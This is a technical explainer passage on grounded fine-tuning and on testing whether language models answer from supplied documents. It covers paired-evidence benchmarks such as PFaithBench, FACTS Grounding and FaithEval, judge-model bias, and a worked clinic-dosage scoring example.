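In one contrary result, Qwen3-14B lost closed-book accuracy when Uzunoglu and colleagues trained it on supporting documents. Having to memorise unfamiliar answers probably didn't cause the loss, because the documents supported the answers. Grounded training may itself reduce closed-book accuracy somewhat. These results don't measure whether a model trained on answers it can always find in a supplied document becomes more or less willing to guess without one.

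### Which remedy suits which situation

Closed-book training can also make a model worse at using retrieved documents. In most of Park and colleagues' runs, models got worse at using the news in a prompt while they were memorizing that same news, although longer training often reversed this. A team that can search its documents should have a good reason to train the same facts into the weights.

| Situation | Remedy to try first | Main drawback |
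|---|---|---|
| Search available, documents change, model reads them well | Untuned model with retrieval, plus worked examples for style | Longer prompts, and no help when the search fails |
| Search available, documents change, model picks the wrong line or answers from memory | Grounded fine-tuning, with edited passages and prompts that lack the answer | Costly examples, and the model will follow an outdated page |
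| Search available, documents stable | Untuned retrieval, then a comparison of grounded and closed-book training | Closed-book training may weaken the use of passages |
| No search, only expert style needed | Closed-book training without unknown claims, or with frozen feed-forward layers | Fewer facts and more refusals, or slightly worse answers |
| No search, stable expert facts needed | Self-distillation, with many varied questions about each fact | Facts go out of date and need retraining |
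| No search, changing expert facts needed | The document itself in every prompt, if it fits | None of the closed-book remedies keeps up with changes |
| Large mixed dataset that nobody can sort | Self-distillation, or KnownPatch if a second model is too expensive | With KnownPatch, unclear how many new facts survive |

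## Testing the trained model

Suppose the invented clinic fine-tunes a model, asks it 200 questions with the right page in each prompt, and gets 160 correct answers. The 80% accuracy can't show whether those answers came from the pages or from the training data. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the training method that did best on ordinary documents also produced the model that most often repeated its old answer after a document was edited.

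Trained models that are equally accurate when given the evidence can differ widely in how often they decline to answer without it. PFaithBench, a benchmark by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, asks each question once with the evidence and once without it. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, answered 78.3% and 78.4% of the questions correctly when the context contained the answer. When the key information was missing, the 4B model declined to answer 42.4% of the questions and the 9B model 82.7%. A team that looked only at accuracy might well choose the 4B model because it is cheaper to run.

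### Asking each question in five ways

A better test keeps the question fixed and changes the passages.

| Condition | Invented clinic prompt | Right response | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage | The protocol page with the 20 mg limit | 20 mg a day | Accuracy, over-abstention |
| Distractors added | The same page, plus the pages on healthy adults and vaccine storage | 20 mg a day | Accuracy lost compared with the protocol page alone |
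| Answer removed | The same three pages without the dose sentence | The pages do not give the limit | Over-answering, leakage (correct answers without the evidence) |
| Answer changed | The same three pages with a limit of 10 mg | 10 mg a day | Accuracy on edited pages, bypass rate |
| No passages | The question alone | The model does not know the clinic's limit | Wrong answers, and accuracy on general questions |

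The last three conditions in the table include the distractors, so the results with the answer removed or changed should be compared with the distractor condition. If the model answers "20 mg" when given the edited pages, the answer must come from memory, because that figure no longer appears on any of them. An answer of "40 mg" is ambiguous, because it is both the model's original belief and the figure on the page for healthy adults. Testing the model once with only the edited protocol page would show which source it used.

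The condition without passages needs two sets of questions. Questions about the clinic's own rules test for fabrication, because the model has no legitimate way to know the answers. General questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning test for forgetting. The report has to include both wrong and correct answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of a set of factual questions correctly. Without the 45% requirement, a model that declined every question would have the lowest rate.

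Testers should also run the whole test on the untuned model, so they can tell what fine-tuning changed. It also helps to draw some questions from the training documents and some from documents the model has never seen. If leakage is much higher on the training documents, the model has probably memorised them. A response can get the dose right and still add an invented blood test, so someone should check the individual claims in at least a sample of the responses.

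### How PFaithBench builds and scores its pairs

PFaithBench covers the conditions with the answer present and removed. It has 3,344 pairs in four parts:

- 1,000 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.
- 762 single-hop questions from SQuAD.
- 791 questions from ConFiQA with true passages.
- 791 ConFiQA pairs with passages that contradict real-world facts.

As with their training data, the researchers removed the evidence by having Qwen3-32B rewrite the SQuAD and ConFiQA contexts. Two students checked 1,000 rewrites from each dataset and kept 762 from SQuAD and 791 from ConFiQA. The researchers kept all 1,000 multi-hop contexts, but the paper is inconsistent about whether anyone checked them.

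One SQuAD question asks what year Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The original passage mentions the beginnings of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852", and the rewrite omits those words. The rest of the passage lists Supreme Court cases from 1923, 1925, 1972 and 1976, so a model could still copy one of four wrong years.

The share of right decisions, the first of the benchmark's two joint scores, lets a wrong answer pass when the evidence is present. The second joint score is stricter, and a separate measure tracks leakage. With y⁺ and y⁻ again standing for the responses with and without the evidence, and C for a correct answer, they are

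strict score = P(y⁺ = C, and y⁻ = IDK)

leakage = P(y⁻ = C)

The strict score is the most useful single number, because a model gets credit only if it answers a question correctly from the evidence and declines to answer the same question when the evidence is missing.

Leakage is a rougher measure because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a question asks which of two films came out first, for example, a guess has even odds of being right. After training only on answerable prompts, Llama-3.1-8B answered nearly everything, with or without evidence. With the evidence removed, it was right on 30.0% of the ConFiQA questions whose expected answers were true but only 1.8% of those whose expected answers were false. The model couldn't have remembered made-up false answers, so guessing and leftover clues probably account for only a few percentage points on ConFiQA, though they may account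 for much more on multi-hop questions.

Leakage also doesn't count wrong answers recalled from memory. If the clinic's model answers "40 mg" when given the shortened protocol page, the judge labels the answer wrong and leakage stays at zero. Only over-answering counts this mistake, which is more dangerous for the clinic than a correct answer from memory.

### Scoring 200 invented pairs

Suppose the clinic tests two fine-tuned models on 200 questions from its training documents, with and without the sentence that contains the answer. The table counts each combination of responses.

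| With the answer, then without it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, then declined | 140 | 60 |
| Correct, then correct | 6 | 70 |
| Correct, then wrong | 14 | 30 |
| Wrong, then declined | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong, then correct | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 6 | 18 |
| Declined, then declined | 18 | 8 |
| Declined, then wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The scores follow by adding rows and dividing by 200.

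| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the answer present | 160 / 200 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| Over-abstention | 20 / 200 = 10% | 10 / 200 = 5% |
| Over-answering | 28 / 200 = 14% | 124 / 200 = 62% |
| Leakage | 6 / 200 = 3% | 74 / 200 = 37% |
| Right decisions | 154 / 200 = 77% | 68 / 200 = 34% |
| Strict score | 140 / 200 = 70% | 60 / 200 = 30% |

On an ordinary test, Model B would look slightly better, with the same accuracy and half as many needless refusals. But it answers 62% of the questions when the pages don't contain the answer. The clinic's rules weren't in any public model's pretraining data, so Model B must have memorised many of them during fine-tuning to answer these questions correctly.

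The answer-changed condition would confirm this. Suppose that, of the 160 questions each model got right on the original pages, Model A keeps the old answer on 8 edited pages and Model B on 56. Their bypass rates are 8 / 160 = 5% and 56 / 160 = 35%, so Model B will often keep giving the old limit after the clinic lowers it.

Separate tests of answering and declining can't replace the pairs. If a model answers correctly with frequency a and declines correctly with frequency d, its strict score can be anywhere from a + d − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and d. Model A answers correctly 80% of the time and declines correctly 86% of the time, which is consistent with any strict score from 66% to 80%.

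Two hundred pairs are enough to tell these models apart. The 95% margin of error on Model A's strict score is about ±6 points. The clinic would need many more questions to choose between two checkpoints that differ by 3 points.

### The survey of open-weight models

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested 27 models, 12 of them in two modes, which gave 39 sets of results. They report that in 35 of these the model over-answers more than it over-abstains, although the averages in their table give 34. The clearest exception is Olmo-3-7B, which declined 48.4% of the questions it had the evidence to answer.

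Every model showed some leakage, and within most families it rose with model size, as one would expect if larger models store more knowledge. A larger model therefore isn't automatically safer for answering from documents. The researchers suspect that models over-answer in general partly because reward schemes give no credit for abstaining.

The 12 models with two modes can either write out long reasoning before they answer, which is called thinking, or answer without it. The table gives averages in per cent.

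| Models | Mode | Correct with evidence | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, six sizes | Non-thinking | 64.8 | 33.7 | 14.5 | 42.6 |
| | Thinking | 74.9 | 59.7 | 3.7 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3.5, five sizes | Non-thinking | 72.1 | 35.3 | 7.1 | 45.5 |
| | Thinking | 75.0 | 46.6 | 5.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Non-thinking | 78.5 | 27.9 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
| | Thinking | 81.4 | 56.6 | 2.1 | 33.8 |

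Thinking raised accuracy but lowered the strict score, so accuracy alone is again misleading. Over-answering rose in 10 of the 12 models. In the Qwen3.5 family, leakage fell from 8.8% to 6.9% while over-answering rose by 11 points, so the additional answers were mostly wrong.

The thinking and non-thinking modes differ less than their labels suggest, since the prompt told every model to reason step by step before answering. The two smallest Qwen3 models, 0.6B and 1.7B, also scored almost the same as each other on every part of the benchmark in both modes, which could mean that the researchers tested one of them twice. With both left out, over-answering for the other four sizes still rises from 26.5% without thinking to 47.3% with it.

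By contrast, thinking raised Qwen3.5-9B's strict score from 52.5% to 64.4%, the highest in the survey, but lowered the score of the 27B model in the same family from 53.8% to 34.6%. This difference has no obvious explanation, so a team should test its model in the mode it plans to use.

### FACTS Grounding and FaithEval

All 27 models in the survey have open weights. Google's FACTS Grounding is a widely used test for closed models. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has 1,719 examples, of which 859 are private. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, an instruction to use only that document, and a request that needs a long response, such as a summary.

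*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of the grounding benchmark. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, evaluate each response, which fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. Responses too vague to answer the request also fail, so a model can't score well by saying very little. The table compares some of the grounding scores with scores on a closed-book test from the same suite.

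| Model | Grounding | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Knowing a lot and sticking to a document appear to be different skills. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory, but 5 points lower on grounding. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17% as of March 25, 2026. Later models may have passed it.

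The judges' errors limit what can be concluded from these scores. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses, and the counts here are calculated from their published rates. People rated 252 responses as grounded and 68 as not grounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 and wrongly rejected 42 of the 252, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. Gemini agreed with the human ratings 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. Calling every response grounded would have agreed 79% of the time but caught none of the ungrounded responses.

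If the judges made errors at those rates on the leaderboard, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%. GPT-5.2's 76.17% would then be close to the highest possible score. The error rates probably vary from model to model, so the 78% is only a rough estimate. Both judges also graded their own responses and placed in the top three in December 2025, which is a little uncomfortable.

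FACTS Grounding leaves out requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. More importantly for grounded fine-tuning, it has no second version of each document with the answer changed or removed. A response written from memory passes if the document agrees with it, so Model B could do well.

FaithEval comes closer to the five conditions. According to *aiXamine* (2025), it has 4,992 questions with contexts, in three groups. In the first, the context lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In the second, documents disagree and the model should report a conflict. In the third, the context contradicts common knowledge and the model should follow the context anyway. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that, in the original results, models often relied on common knowledge in the third group and newer models were not necessarily more faithful.

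The test is still used in *Thomson* (2026), which includes 2,400 unanswerable and 1,500 inconsistent items because lawyers face both problems. In one example, the question is whether more people drove alone or carpooled in 2009, but the context gives the number driving alone for 2009 and the number carpooling only for 2015. This is a good kind of trap because the context has a figure for each group and only the year of the carpooling figure is wrong.

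FaithEval's main weakness is that its groups use different questions. If a model does worse on unanswerable contexts than on contradictory ones, the questions in the unanswerable group may be harder. FaithEval also can't yield a strict score, which requires both responses to the same question.

### Good retrieval does not guarantee faithful answers

A person chooses the passages in the five-condition test, but a search system chooses them once the model is in use. Improving the search may do little for faithfulness. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) ran 167 combinations of search and answering components. They measured retrieval with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. Their faithfulness score measures how far the retrieved text supports the claims in the answer.

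Across matched combinations, the correlation between retrieval quality and faithfulness was −0.01, essentially zero. About 5% of the combinations had high faithfulness with poor retrieval, and 6% had the reverse. The choice of embedding model, which turns text into vectors for the search, had one of the strongest associations with retrieval quality and almost none with faithfulness. Rewriting the query and checking the evidence or draft answer mattered most for faithfulness.

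An answer can be faithful to the retrieved text and still be wrong, because faithfulness doesn't measure whether the system found the right page. Suppose a clinic's search returns only the page on healthy adults, and the model repeats "40 mg a day" from it. The answer matches the page, but the dose is twice what is safe for a patient with kidney disease.

However, the near-zero correlation may exaggerate how independent retrieval and faithfulness are. Levy and colleagues measured retrieval on 93 queries and faithfulness on a different set of 56, and noise in samples that small pulls a correlation towards zero. They did find the same pattern within each benchmark. Across their four recommended systems, the two measures also look more related than the correlation suggests, because the fastest system was worst on both. Among the other three, faithfulness fell as retrieval improved, from 0.916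 for the system with the worst retrieval (0.804) to 0.739 for the one with the best (0.860).

For the clinic, this means recording, for each question in the end-to-end test, whether the right page reached the prompt. If the page was missing and the answer was wrong, the search failed, and more fine-tuning on grounded demonstrations won't fix that.

### When the judge has its own opinion

Most of these scores depend on a language model to grade the answers, and its grades are least reliable when the passages contradict what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judge models often fail to follow the supplied reference answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Sun, Bai and Dredze observed the same failure in GPT-4o and suspect stronger models could make the problem worse.

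This is a problem for the answer-changed condition, which consists entirely of such conflicts. A judge that has learned a 40 mg limit may mark "10 mg a day" wrong even though the edited protocol supports it. A model that answers from its passages then loses points, which makes it harder to distinguish from one that relies on memory.

The PFaithBench judge prompt says to treat the reference answer as authoritative even if it is counterfactual, and to count a guess after a disclaimer as an answer, so "I'm not sure, but probably 40 mg" doesn't count as declining. These rules are sensible, but they may not stop the judge's bias toward real-world facts. No model in the survey got more than 54.2% of the altered ConFiQA questions right with the evidence present, while the highest score with true passages was 90.4%. Most of that gap is probably real, since models do fall back on memory, but judge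 errors could account for some of it.

Judges also disagree when there is no such conflict. When Levy and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rescore 220 examples that GPT-5.1 had marked, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.44. In a separate comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores shifted but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. A faithfulness score of 0.91 therefore means little by itself, and only scores from the same judge are comparable.

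The clinic can avoid much of this trouble because its answers are short. A program can extract the dose and unit from the final answer and compare them with the reference, without relying on any prior belief about the correct dose. For longer responses, the clinic could give the judge some answers that the pharmacist has already marked, including correct and incorrect ones for edited pages, and calculate the judge's error rate separately for each condition. If the judge rejects many correct answers for edited pages but few for the originals, the pharmacist should mark the answers for edited pages by hand.
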